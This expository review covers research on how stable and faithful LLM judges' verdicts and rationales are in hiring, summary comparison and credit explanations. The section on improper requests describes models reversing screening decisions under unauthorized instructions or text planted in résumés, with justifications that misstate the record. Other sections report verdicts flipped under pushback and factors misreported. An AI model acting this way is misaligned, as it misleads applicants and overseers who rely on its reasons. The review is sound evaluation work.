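A model can also produce similar totals in two runs while deciding individual cases differently. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), GPT-5.4 screened the same 1,131 research records twice to decide which ones deserved a closer look. The two runs kept similar numbers of records and were about equally accurate, but their decisions differed on 94 records (8.3%). Of the 316 records that were actually relevant, 29 were kept in only one of the runs.

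In hiring, the measured consistency of a model's decisions depends heavily on what counts as the verdict. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) had two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, assess 572 CVs for jobs in 11 occupations. The models rated each CV on seven criteria, including required skills, experience and education. A fixed formula turned the ratings into a score from 0 to 100, which determined whether the candidate was labeled a fit. The researchers repeated the whole procedure seven times.

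The labels were fairly stable across runs, but the shortlists of the five best candidates for each occupation were not. A run's label differed from the CV's most common label in 5.6% of cases for GPT-6 Luna and 1.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol. The shortlists were compared with a reference shortlist based on each candidate's average score over all seven runs. A typical run left out 29.6% of the reference shortlist with GPT-6 Luna (about one and a half of the five candidates) and 18.3% with GPT-6.1 Sol (nearly one). This is partly because the models' scores are coarse, so several candidates often tie for the last place.

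Ul Haq and colleagues also tested two "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and generate no text, so they give no rationales to compare. One of them, Laya, gave identical results in every run, and the other, JEV, changed only 0.7% of its labels. Users of the two OpenAI models could not get this stability by lowering the temperature, because OpenAI's interface does not accept a custom temperature while a model's reasoning mode is on.

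The results of these studies are not directly comparable, because some count pairs of runs that disagree, others count departures from the majority, and others count cases with any disagreement. The tasks also differ in the number of possible answers, and a yes-or-no question leaves much less room for variation than an open-ended one. In the study by Desai and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 had to name the author of a Reddit comment without a list of candidates, and it gave the same name in all five runs for only 32.6% of the comments.

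### Rare outliers

The variation in Shergadwala's word counts affected most runs. Turner and colleagues had four open models, run on their own computers, judge each network traffic record 30 times, which produced 43,200 explanations in total. They often found isolated outliers rather than variation across most runs. Outliers matter here because an analyst may rely on a model's explanation when deciding whether to act on an alert. Models that did well in a single pass could still differ in how stable their decisions and explanations were.

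An outlier of this kind is hard to catch. If a model gives an aberrant explanation for some record in one of every 30 runs on average, five runs have only a 16% chance of including one, and it takes 89 runs to reach 95%. A few reruns are therefore enough to show that a judge's word counts are unreliable, but not to rule out a rare and seriously aberrant explanation.

Turner and colleagues measured each explanation's distance from the average embedding, which identifies runs that need a closer look but does not show what is wrong with them. A distant explanation might give a new reason, support a different verdict or merely use unusual words, and someone has to read it to find out which. The difference matters in security because an explanation that misdescribes the traffic could send an analyst to investigate the wrong thing, whereas an oddly worded one would do little harm.

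### Restarting the reasoning partway through

The studies so far compare finished outputs. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) instead used repeated sampling to estimate how individual sentences in a model's reasoning affect its decision. In one experiment, the small open model Qwen3-8B read a résumé, reasoned in writing, and then answered yes or no on whether to interview the candidate for a mid-level IT job. Each résumé came in four versions that differed only in the candidate's name and email address. The names were stereotypically those of a Black woman, a Black man, a White woman or a White man.

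The researchers ran the experiment in these steps:

1. They ran every prompt in an existing dataset 100 times and selected eight résumés for which the answer varied. On average, the model said yes 46.3% of the time.
2. They generated 500 reasoning texts for each résumé and name, or 16,000 in all.
3. They went through each text sentence by sentence. At every sentence, they discarded the rest of the text and let the model write a new ending once.
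4. They replaced names and pronouns with neutral words and grouped the sentences for each résumé into 32 clusters with similar meanings.
5. For each cluster, they estimated how much the chance of an interview changed when the model wrote a sentence of that kind.

In symbols, the effect of a cluster C is an average over the sentences sᵢ that belong to it:

Effect(C) = average of [p(yes | text up to and including sᵢ) − p(yes | text before sᵢ)]

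Suppose new endings that start just before a remark about overqualification lead to an interview 46% of the time, and those that start just after it do so 36% of the time. The effect of such remarks is then −10 percentage points. One new ending per sentence gives very little information about that sentence, since the outcome can only be yes or no. Clustering similar sentences from many texts makes the estimate usable.

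This procedure gives more information than a tally of reasons. Some of the common sentences that pushed hardest toward rejection described the candidate as overqualified. Sentences about strengths unrelated to the job, such as being bilingual in English and Spanish, often pushed toward rejection too. A recruiter who read the sentence about being bilingual in a single rationale would probably count it in the candidate's favor.

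The experiment also detected an influence of the candidate's name, which the texts almost never mentioned. Macar and colleagues compared the Black female and White male names, whose interview rates had differed most in an earlier study. Sentences that appeared more often with the Black female name tended to raise the chance of an interview. The correlation was weak (0.25) but unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004). The name seems to have shifted which considerations the model brought up, and those considerations then shifted the decision. No single text would have revealed this, because each one discusses ordinary matters such as seniority and skills.

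A separate statistical analysis estimated that differences in which sentences appeared could account for 77.5% of the effect of the name on the decision, averaged over the eight résumés. The result was significant for five of them. This figure deserves more caution than the effects of the clusters, because the analysis used only the original texts and none of the new endings, and a sentence can predict the decision without influencing it. For example, texts that contained "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in rejection 99% of the time, but the sentence had almost no effect of its own because the earlier reasoning had already settled the answer. If any of the clusters in the statistical analysis contained sentences like this one, the 77.5% would partly reflect statements of a decision already reached.

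The evidence comes from one small model and eight résumés. The texts were working notes written before the decision, which may differ from the reasons a company would send to an applicant. Even so, the experiment shows that researchers can learn something about causes from repeated runs if they intervene in the text, but not if they only count how often each reason appears.

### When every run gives the same verdict

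Macar and colleagues chose résumés that the model advanced in some runs and rejected in others, because their method requires that variation. In the screening case, all 50 runs end in rejection. If the model had reasoned before deciding and a researcher restarted those 50 texts at every sentence, nearly all the new endings would presumably be rejections too. Every cluster would have an effect of about zero, because the chance of advancing would be close to zero before and after each sentence.

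The restarts would therefore be no better than the tally at showing whether each weakness was enough for a rejection or the reasoning had no effect. The verdict might depend on something that none of the 50 texts mentions, such as the applicant's name. More runs would make the tally of the four reasons more exact and might turn up a fifth, but they would not settle the question, because every run starts from the same application. If that application lacks the certificate, no number of runs can show what the model would have decided with it.

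## Changing the wording, the labels or the order

A researcher can keep the case the same and alter one irrelevant detail, such as a label, a phrase or the order of the candidates. If the verdict then changes more often than it does when the unaltered prompt is rerun, the alteration influenced it, and a rationale that attributes the verdict entirely to the candidate's merits is incomplete. If the verdict stays the same, the researcher can still check whether the rationale changed.

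Most experiments of this kind record only the verdict, so they show how often an irrelevant detail changes it but not how the model explained its decision.

### Labels on the same texts

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) compared rationales as well as verdicts. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each judged 1,000 pairs of summaries at temperature zero. For each pair, the model read the source document, named the better summary or called a tie, and then explained its choice in two to four sentences. In most of the tests, a single language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither was much better than the other. Two people checked 100 of the pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92.

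The researchers kept the texts fixed and varied the labels that said where each summary came from. There were five conditions:

- no labels;
- true labels, which credited summary 1 to a language model and summary 2 to an older program that extracts sentences;
- false labels, which swapped the two credits;
- placebo labels, which looked credible but carried no relevant information;
- false labels followed by a correction, after which the model could revise its verdict.

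("True" is a loose name here, since a language model had usually written both summaries.)

The next table gives the share of pairs in which each judge preferred summary 1. The judges never declared a tie in these tests, although their instructions allowed ties.

| Judge | No labels | True labels | False labels | Placebo labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 54% | 100% | 80% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 86% | 76% | 68% |
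| Mistral-7B | 55% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% | 75% | 75% | 23% |
| Zephyr-7B | 51% | 100% | 100% | 92% |

The meaning of the labels cannot explain most of the shift. The column for true labels looks like favoritism toward text credited to a language model, but every judge still preferred summary 1 when the false labels credited summary 2 to a language model. A simple preference for the first position should not explain the shift either, because the researchers say they randomized the order of presentation. Adding labels clearly disturbed the verdicts of these small models, but the reason is unclear.

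After the correction, the judges revised between 76% and 85% of their verdicts. Mistral and Zephyr had chosen summary 1 every time under the false labels, so all their revisions moved away from the summary that the corrected labels credited to a language model. They may have been reacting to being corrected, regardless of what the correction was.

### Checking the drift figure

For pairs on which the false labels left the verdict unchanged, Tapwal and colleagues measured how far the rationale had moved. They turned each rationale into an embedding and calculated:

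δ(x, y) = [1 − cos(x, y)] / 2

Drift = (1/|S|) Σ δ(rationale with false labels, rationale with no labels), summed over the pairs in S

Here S is the set of pairs with the same verdict in both conditions. Drift reverses a cosine consistency score, so it is 0 when two embeddings point the same way, 0.5 when they are perpendicular and 1 when they point in opposite directions. The paper reports drift of about 0.75 to 0.81 for all five models and takes this as evidence of substantial rewriting.

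Those values are hard to believe on the stated scale. Solving the formula for the cosine gives 1 − 2δ, so a drift of 0.75 to 0.81 means an average cosine of −0.50 to −0.62. The two rationales discuss the same summaries, in the same language, in support of the same verdict, and embeddings of such texts almost always have a positive cosine. By this formula, even the justifications by different models in *Same Text, Different Numbers* would have an average drift of only 0.14 to 0.30. In the style tests from the paper that reports the high values, researchers padded one summary or gave it a more confident tone, and the drifts were 0.08 to 0.28 by what should be the same measure. The high figures may instead be the share of rationales whose drift passed some threshold, a statistic that the paper also defines. The paper doesn't label them that way, and until someone clarifies what they measure,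 they can't be used to judge how much the rationales changed.

The paper also has no rerun of the unchanged prompt for comparison. Reruns at temperature zero on the researchers' own machines might have been identical, but they would have been a weak control, because any edit to a prompt can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied. The placebo labels are a better control, and the paper reports high drift across all its label conditions. The drift is therefore not evidence that the rationales responded to the labels' meaning.

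A more direct measure of such a response was the share of rationales whose embeddings were closer to a description of the favored label than to a description of its opposite. The share was 43% for Mistral, 25% to 35% for Llama and at most 10% for the other three judges. Tapwal and colleagues describe Mistral and Llama as the most strongly aligned, but even Mistral's share was below half. The paper does not give the share for rationales written without labels, so it is unclear whether 43% is high or low.

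### Fixing the evidence before the scores

The paper's proposed remedy, called Proof-Before-Preference, changes the procedure in three steps:

1. The model writes notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of each summary, and supports every note with a quotation or a reference to a passage. It gives no verdict yet.
2. The software locks the notes. The model then scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only the notes.
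3. The scores, with equal weights, determine the verdict, and the model justifies it in one sentence that refers to the notes.

This almost eliminated the effect of the labels. Averaged over the five models, the judges called a tie in 89% of pairs, both without labels and with true, false or placebo labels. After a correction, they revised 5% to 22% of their verdicts. Asking a judge to consider the same four criteria without locking any notes was much less effective. Judges given that prompt chose summary 1 in 14% of pairs without labels and 79% of pairs with true labels.

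The many ties make the remedy hard to assess. Most of the pairs really were close to equal, so a tie was usually the right answer. But a judge that answered "tie" to everything would also be perfectly immune to labels, and the paper does not separately report how often the evidence-first judges picked the better of two clearly unequal summaries. (In a check with two identical texts under different labels, the judges called a tie about 98% of the time. The paper does not say which prompt they used.)

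The rationales also changed less with locked notes. In the style tests, drift was 0.08 to 0.11 with locked notes and 0.13 to 0.18 with the ordinary prompt. Part of that gap may come from the format, because a single sentence tied to fixed notes can vary less than a free explanation of two to four sentences. The labels also remained visible while the model wrote its notes. If a label slanted the notes, locking them would preserve the slant, even though the final justification would cite them accurately.

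### Rewording the instructions

Two recruiters might ask the same question as "Is this applicant qualified?" and "Does this applicant meet the requirements?". Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured how often this kind of rewording changes a verdict. Their benchmark has 880 items with human labels, and 25 models judged them. Each item went to a judge four times: with one wording, with the same wording again, with a different wording, and with that second wording again. The cost of rewording is the difference between two rates of agreement:

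Cost = agreement between reruns − agreement between wordings

| Task | Possible answers | Judges included | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 19 | 18.1 points |
| Decide whether a statement is factually correct | yes or no | 24 | 5.7 points |
| Choose the response that people preferred | A or B | 20 | 4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant passage | A or B | 24 | 3.4 points |

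Bellibatlu and colleagues treat a loss of two points as the smallest that matters in practice. They did not count models from the same developer as independent evidence, because such models tend to share weaknesses. On that basis, only the losses for coherence and factual accuracy were clearly above two points.

Much of the loss for coherence came from the five-point scale. When the researchers grouped the ratings into "high" (4 or 5) and "low" (1 to 3), the loss shrank from 18.1 to 7.4 points. A free-text rationale can vary in far more ways than a five-point rating, so it may be even more sensitive, but *JudgeSense* cannot test this because its judges return only a label.

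The study also assumes that the two wordings ask for the same thing. An automatic check confirmed that they had the same possible answers and did not reverse the question, but no independent person rated the 40 pairs of instructions. This matters because an earlier version of the benchmark, since withdrawn, contained a template that swapped the meaning of the answers, which made every judge look unstable. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, added random 64-character strings to the prompt instead of using paraphrases, because paraphrases can subtly change the meaning of a rule.

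### Why noisy reasons can hide the effect of a rewording

Noise can make a judge look insensitive to wording, because if its verdicts already vary between reruns, there is less agreement for a change of wording to reduce. Bellibatlu and colleagues saw this when they ran Claude Haiku 4.5 inside an agent program that sent the items in batches of 50. On coherence, its agreement between reruns fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, and its agreement between wordings fell from 79.2% to 56.0%. The gap between the two rates, which is the apparent effect of rewording, shrank from 20.6 points to 12.4 even though the judge had become less reliable on both. The researchers therefore excluded any result in which a judge's reruns agreed less than 90% of the time.

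The mathematics matters even more for rationales. Let pₖ be the probability of answer k under one wording and qₖ its probability under the other. The expected cost is then:

½ (Σ pₖ² + Σ qₖ²) − Σ pₖqₖ = ½ Σ (pₖ − qₖ)²

If a judge always says "yes" under one wording and always says "no" under the other, agreement falls from 100% between reruns of the same wording to 0% between wordings. That is a drop of 1, the highest possible value. In the screening case, the main reason already varies between reruns, with four options at 44%, 30%, 18% and 8%. Suppose a rewording swaps the top two, so that short tenure now leads with 44% and the missing certificate falls to 30%. The most common reason changes, but agreement on the main reason falls only from 32% between reruns to 30% between wordings, a drop of ½ (0.14² + 0.14²), or about 0.02.

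Comparing the two tallies directly is more informative but takes many runs. A researcher would need about 180 runs with each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting the certificate's fall from 44% to 30% at the usual 5% significance level.

### Rewriting the résumé

Applicants present the same qualifications in different ways, and a screening model should ignore most of those differences. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and wrote five versions of each résumé. One was a plain version with bullet points, and the other four added repetitive summaries, turned the bullets into paragraphs, polished the style, or imitated the errors that appear when software extracts text from a formatted document. An automatic check rejected 5 of the 510 résumés because the rewriting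 had altered the evidence.

Six small open models scored each résumé separately, and the candidate with the higher score won each comparison between two candidates. Depending on the model, 28.5% to 45.6% of outcomes changed when both candidates' résumés were swapped for another version. Llama-3.1-8B, the model that best recognized stronger candidates, scored the stronger one higher in 78.1% of comparisons, but 29.6% of its decisions still changed. In the researchers' breakdown by type of change for Qwen2.5-7B, extraction errors changed the largest share of decisions (47.2%) and repetitive summaries the smallest (25.2%).

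These rates probably overstate the effect of presentation. The researchers counted a move into or out of a tie as a changed decision. Each occupation had six candidates at three levels of competence, so 3 of the 15 possible pairs contained two equally qualified people, and a one-point difference could decide between them. The researchers also did not rerun identical inputs, so some changes may have had nothing to do with presentation. The models are small and date from 2024. They returned scores without rationales, so the experiment cannot show whether an applicant who lost because of a badly extracted document would receive a rationale about experience.

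### The order of candidates

In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested how the order of candidates affects a model's comparison of them. They used four recent open models: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. They started with one invented résumé for each of 14 jobs, and made 14 variants of each by removing required qualifications or adding preferred ones. This gave them 210 résumés with an intended order of strength, although experts agreed with that order in only about 80% of their judgments.

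In one test, each model saw two résumés and had to choose the stronger candidate or call a tie. All four models picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second. The paper reports a difference of 58% for Nemotron and 45% for DeepSeek, but does not say whether these are percentage points or relative increases. If they are percentage points, Nemotron chose the stronger résumé at most 42% of the time when it came first. If they are relative, a rise from 49% to 77% would fit. Both models chose the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. Roy and colleagues conclude that the weaker résumé was more likely to win in that order, but this does not quite follow, because some of the other results could have been ties.

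The models also chose one candidate from lists of four, in all 24 possible orders. They chose the strongest candidate most often when it was listed last, and less often the closer it was to the top. This is good evidence of an order effect, because random variation between runs would not produce such a regular pattern in every model.

Other tasks show the opposite preference. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (Lin, Seth and colleagues, 2026) tested open models on questions about documents and medical diagnoses, with up to 160 possible answers in the main tests. The longer the list, the more the models favored early options, and the harder it became for a correct answer near the end to displace an earlier favorite. The study differs from the hiring audit in task, list length and choice of models, so comparing the two cannot show which difference reverses the preference. Given these opposite results,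 an employer cannot correct for order by assuming that the first or the last candidate always has an advantage.

Labels can add a further bias. Candidates in a long list need short identifiers, and Du and Liu (2026), in *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models*, distinguish a preference for a place in the list from a preference for an identifier such as "A". An experiment can separate the two by changing the identifiers and the order independently, rather than always listing candidate A first.

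How much order matters also depends on the judge and the task. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight models compared chatbot responses that contained advertising. Swapping the responses produced inconsistent verdicts in 31.4% of cases on average, and in 24.4% for the most consistent judge. Those rates would also include changes that a plain rerun might have caused. The nine newer models in *Jagged Judges*, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Opus, changed only 2% to 9% of their verdicts on average across plain reruns, random strings and swaps in the order of two opposing arguments. However, they were classifying single items, not choosing between candidates, and on five-point scales the researchers ignored changes of one point.

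Writing out the reasoning before the verdict does not necessarily protect against order effects. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared judgments of the same pairs in both orders, with and without written reasoning. Removing the reasoning consistently reduced the mean squared difference between the two orders, even where the average difference grew. Squaring gives extra weight to large differences, so this result means that judges that reasoned first had more cases of extreme order bias.

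### How true rationales can leave out the order

In a hypothetical example of how order can affect rationales, a model compares the same two applicants, A and B, 200 times, with A first in half of the runs.

| | A wins | B wins |
|---|---|---|
| A comes first | 80 | 20 |
| B comes first | 30 | 70 |

Suppose that every rationale for A praises her certificate, and every rationale for B praises his long service in earlier jobs. Both claims are true, and no rationale mentions the order. The rationales for each verdict agree perfectly, so the consistency scores that compare only runs with the same verdict would not reveal a problem. Neither would checking the rationales against the résumés.

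Yet the applicant whose résumé came first won 150 of the 200 comparisons. A won 80 out of 100 when hers came first and only 30 out of 100 when it came second, so at least 50 of those 80 wins depended on the order. An applicant who asked why she had lost to A would hear about the certificate, when in many cases she could have won with the same résumé in the other position.

The certificate might still have played a part. Reading about A first could lead the model to give her certificate enough weight to decide the verdict. The rationale would then be true but incomplete, much like the résumé texts in which Macar and colleagues found that a candidate's name influenced which considerations came up. Alternatively, the order could determine the verdict directly and the model could then pick out something to praise in the winner, which would produce the same wins and rationales.

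To separate these possibilities, a researcher would have to record the merits as well as the winner. For example, the model could list the strengths of both applicants before choosing, several times in each order. If A's certificate appeared less often when she came second, the order would be affecting what the model noticed or thought worth mentioning. If the lists stayed the same while the winner changed, the effect would have to lie in how the model weighed the merits or in the choice itself. The order experiments by Roy and colleagues and Lin and colleagues report only the choices, and so do the order tests in *LLMAdBench* and *Jagged Judges*. (The hiring audit does check justifications, but in a separate test of attempts to manipulate the model.)

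The usual precaution is to judge each pair in both orders. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) points out that this doubles the number of judgments, even though many pairs will give the same winner both times. When the winner changes, exactly one of the two verdicts can be correct, so the change shows that the judge is unstable but not which order to trust. For longer lists, Lin and colleagues combined answers from several shuffled orders, which raised accuracy by roughly 20 percentage points with 160 options on two datasets.

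Combining the results from both orders makes the verdict fairer but harder to explain. In the invented comparison, A wins overall by 110 to 90. None of the 200 rationales explains that result, because each was written for one run in one order. An employer who sent A's rival one of the 110 rationales in A's favor would leave out the 90 runs that favored the rival.

Assessing each applicant separately avoids the problem of order, but the result can depend on whether the model gives a score or a decision. In the audit by Roy and colleagues, scores from 0 to 100 usually responded to missing qualifications, while decisions to shortlist or reject often did not. For one software job, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when three required qualifications were removed from the résumé, but the model still shortlisted the candidate every time.

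### Challenging a stable verdict

An irrelevant change can also come after the verdict. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, choose the better of two chatbot responses for each of 100 prompts. They then repeated the request, neutrally asked the model to reconsider, or challenged its choice. They challenged it by expressing doubt, saying that experts disagreed, or arguing for a particular response.

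Only 2 of 200 verdicts changed on a rerun, so a repeated-run test would have rated these judges as highly reliable. None changed after the neutral request. When the challenge favored the response that the judge had rejected, 49% changed, and the appeal to experts alone reversed 74%. Where human preferences were available, 64% of the reversals moved away from them.

In a second version of the experiment, the response favored by the challenge was assigned without regard to the judge's first choice, so some challenges supported the original verdict. This time 19.4% of the verdicts changed, but the judges chose the favored response slightly less often after a challenge (49.4%) than after a neutral request (51.3%). If the neutral requests left the original verdicts in place, as they had before, about half of the changes must have been away from the response the challenge supported. The judges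 seem to have reacted more to being challenged than to the content of the challenge, which is also the most likely explanation for the revisions after corrected labels in the summary experiment.

Newer models also change their verdicts. The nine judges in *Jagged Judges* changed 25% to 71% of their verdicts under scripted objections, and where the correct answer was known, most changes were away from it. Claude 4.6 Opus was the most stable under reruns and trivial edits, changing 2% of its verdicts, but it changed 44% under sustained pressure. The researchers deliberately chose items on which judges were likely to be uncertain, so rates for ordinary cases may be lower.

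Dutta and Moharir also compared the judges' justifications before and after a reversal. The overlap averaged only 0.23, and was below 0.20 in 37% of cases. The researchers take this as a sign that the judges were rationalizing the new verdict, not correcting an error in the old one. Low overlap alone cannot establish that, because a judge that had found a real mistake would also write a new justification to defend the other response. The researchers give no overlap figures for verdicts that survived a challenge or for plain reruns, so it is unclear whether 0.23 is unusually low. A more direct test would be to check whether the new justification identifies a real error in the old one.

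## Rationales that contradict the verdict or the record

A reader can find some faults in a single rationale, without rerunning the model or changing its prompt:

- **The rationale argues for the opposite verdict.** The model rejects an applicant but writes that she meets every requirement for the job.
- **It misstates the input.** The model writes that she left three jobs within a year, but her application lists a single employer.
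- **It reverses the direction of a factor.** The model correctly reports her eight years of experience but gives them as a reason for the rejection, although they counted in her favor.

Readers can tell from the model's output alone that a rationale supports the opposite verdict, but they have to check the application to find a misstatement. It is harder to detect when a rationale reverses a factor's effect, because the reader has to know how the factor actually affected the verdict. Common sense can be wrong about this, since the résumé-screening model studied by Macar and colleagues did tend to reject candidates it described as overqualified.

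### Arguments for the opposite verdict

In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had twelve models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compare pairs of chatbot responses and write a rationale before each verdict. Annotators then read 390 of these rationales without seeing the prompts or responses and tried to infer which verdict each one supported. When the model's verdict disagreed with the recorded human preference, annotators inferred the model's verdict from 87% of the rationales and the human preference from 2%. Most of the rest were too unclear to assign. Rationales therefore rarely contradicted their verdicts openly, even when people considered the verdict wrong.

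A language-inference model recovered the judge's own verdict from 70% of the same rationales and the human verdict from 14%, seven times the share that the annotators found. On rationales written by people, the inference model matched the writer's own label only 83% of the time, whereas annotators matched 99% on a control sample. Because the inference model makes such errors, its score of 63% on rationales from the small model Phi-4-mini does not mean that the other 37% contradicted their verdicts.

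Some tasks seem to produce more contradictions than others. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), models judged whether code met its requirements, and sometimes rejected code they had praised or accepted code they had criticized. When the prompt also asked for a repair, contradictory or unclear rationales on one set of programs increased fourfold for Llama 3.1 and ninefold for Mistral Small 3.1, from low levels. GPT-4o labeled the rationales, so some of these cases may be labeling errors.

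A contradiction between the rationale and the verdict also does not show which one is wrong. *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026) describes 31 errors by Claude Sonnet 4 on logic problems with unfamiliar operator names. In each case, every written step was correct but the final answer was wrong, so a reviewer who noticed the mismatch should have trusted the rationale over the verdict.

### Rationales for wrong predictions

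Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, compared DeepSeek-R1's rationales for right and wrong predictions. The model sorted about 102,000 texts into categories and explained each choice. To measure the evidence in each text independently of DeepSeek-R1, Patil trained simple classifiers that give each word a weight for or against a category. Patil then took up to five of the strongest words on each side from every text and counted how many appeared in DeepSeek-R1's explanation.

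| Task | Words in favor, right predictions | Words in favor, wrong predictions | Words against, right predictions | Words against, wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of entity described | 52% | 30% | 12% | 21% |
| News topic | 53% | 47% | 15% | 25% |
| Film review, positive or negative | 28% | 21% | 13% | 20% |

For these figures, Patil defines "in favor" and "against" relative to the category that the simple classifier chose, which may differ from DeepSeek's. Suppose the classifier correctly labels a film review negative, while DeepSeek calls it positive and cites the word "wonderful". That word counts as evidence against, although it supports DeepSeek's verdict. The figures are therefore what one would expect if rationales for wrong verdicts argue for those verdicts, as they did in the study by Mikhailov and colleagues. They do not show that DeepSeek undermined its own verdict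 when it was wrong.

The words that count against the classifier's category do seem to mislead the model. DeepSeek's accuracy on news topics was 87.7% after Patil deleted them, compared with 85.4% after random deletions. A rationale that cites these words may therefore point to the source of an error, but it is a poor warning sign in any individual case because rationales for correct predictions cite them too.

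### When an improper request reverses a hiring decision

In a second study, Roy and colleagues tested whether their four models' justifications held up under attempts at manipulation. The models screened invented résumés under a rule that allowed them to shortlist only candidates who met every mandatory requirement. They marked requirements as met or not met, gave reasons, and stated a decision. The researchers then repeated the assessments with an improper request added, either from a user with no authority to change the rule or in text planted in the résumé.

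The analysis covers 2,191 pairs of assessments in which the request sought the opposite of the original decision. The table shows how often the request introduced a new problem into the justification.

| Model | Decision reversed as requested | Decision unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 42 of 42 | 5 of 491 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24 of 24 | 3 of 606 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 19 of 19 | 0 of 392 |
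| GPT-OSS-120B | 8 of 8 | 0 of 609 |
| Total | 93 of 93 | 8 of 2,098 |

In one published example, a model reassessing the same résumé changed its decision from reject to shortlist and a requirement from "not met" to "met". In another, the model changed its decision from shortlist to reject, but its explanation still supported shortlisting. In a third, the model marked a requirement as "not met" beside evidence that the candidate met it.

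The perfect score in the column for reversed decisions is less surprising given that neither the candidate's qualifications nor the hiring rule had changed. If the original decision was correct, no accurate rationale for the opposite decision existed, so a model that gave in had to misstate the record, contradict its own decision or rely on an exception nobody had the authority to grant.

Roy and colleagues stress that decisions and justifications can change independently and therefore need separate tests. Their pooled figures show a much closer link than that suggests, since 93 of the 101 new problems accompanied a reversal. But an employer usually sees only one assessment, so it cannot tell that a decision has been reversed. Checking the justification against the résumé may be the only way to notice. The 0.4% rate for unchanged decisions is not an error rate for ordinary screening, because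 it excludes problems that existed before the request.

### Reversed factors

Reversed factors are easiest to count when a separate statistical model makes the decision and the language model only explains it. The explanation is not strictly a rationale, because the language model did not make the decision, but it can be checked against a record. Much of this record comes from a method called SHAP, which gives each factor a signed number for how far it moved the prediction up or down in a particular case.

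Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built such a system for consumer loans. In the one case they audited, the statistical model estimated a 94% probability of default for an applicant who earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. They gave Phi-2, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, the four strongest factors and whether each raised or lowered the risk. Phi-2's explanation included four factors that could be checked and described all of them as raising the risk. According to the computed values, only the applicant's housing status raised it, while income, age and the purpose of the loan lowered it. Age was not among the four factors supplied, and the explanation omitted the size of the loan, which was by far the strongest factor.

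This case is very weak evidence of how often such errors happen, as Pratama and Tseng acknowledge. It was the worked example that came with their software, and even if they had picked it at random, one failure in one trial would be compatible with any failure rate from about 3% to 100%. Phi-2 is also a very small model from 2023. The reference values are uncertain too, because income raised the risk for roughly half of the applicants analyzed and lowered it for the rest. The case still refutes the idea that restricting a prompt to computed factors guarantees an accurate explanation.

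*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) reports error rates for five language models. Each model explained 400 unfavorable decisions about credit, promotion, remedial classes and law school admission, and received the three strongest factors with their SHAP values. In the next table, a wrong value is a misstatement of the input.

| Model | Wrong value | Wrong direction | Wrong order of importance |
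|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.1% | 1.4% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.2% | 5.6% | 9.4% |
| Mistral Large | 5.0% | 10.3% | 19.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 7.1% | 23.8% | 27.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.5% | 28.8% | 27.5% |

The rates are per factor, and each explanation has three factors. At most about 4% of Claude's explanations therefore contained a reversed factor, while GPT-4o-mini's averaged nearly one reversed factor each.

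In 86% of the direction errors, the model presented a favorable factor as a reason for the unfavorable decision. Having one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favor in the promotion data, but GPT-4o-mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. It also told some employees with outside job offers that they had received few such offers, and based its explanation on that error. Because women and younger employees more often had one to five years of experience, they received more of the reversed explanations.

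The study's design probably made such errors more common. To get enough unfavorable decisions, Van den Bulck and colleagues set thresholds so low that a 10% predicted chance of failing was enough to send a student to remedial classes. In a third of the student cases, all three of the strongest factors pointed toward passing. Two of the models described strengths as risks, and cited past difficulties in explanations to students who had never failed a class. With a higher threshold, the models would have to explain fewer decisions that went against the evidence.

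Models may do worse when they have to report the factors behind their own verdicts. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025), Gemma-2-9B classified financial records and stated which way each factor had pushed its answer. Its statements matched the measured direction 50.0% of the time, or 57.2% when the prompt also asked for a rationale. This is little better than guessing between two directions. Gemma-2-9B is a small, older model, so newer models may well do better.

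### What automatic checks can catch

Pratama and Tseng propose three checks for explanations of this kind, each of which Phi-2's text would have failed. An explanation must name only factors on the supplied list, give each factor a direction that matches its computed sign, and include the strongest factor.

He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, automated a similar procedure:

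1. A language model reads the explanation and records the rank, direction and value it gives for each factor.
2. Ordinary code compares these entries with the SHAP table and lists any mismatches.
3. A language model rewrites the explanation using that list, and the process repeats.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles, the number of faulty explanations fell from 30 to 3 out of 100. The same extractor guided the rewriting and counted the remaining faults, so the final count would omit any error it consistently missed. An earlier validation of a similar extractor found false alarms but no missed errors. Adding a review step to make the prose smoother brought the number of faulty explanations back up to 25 or 28, depending on the version.

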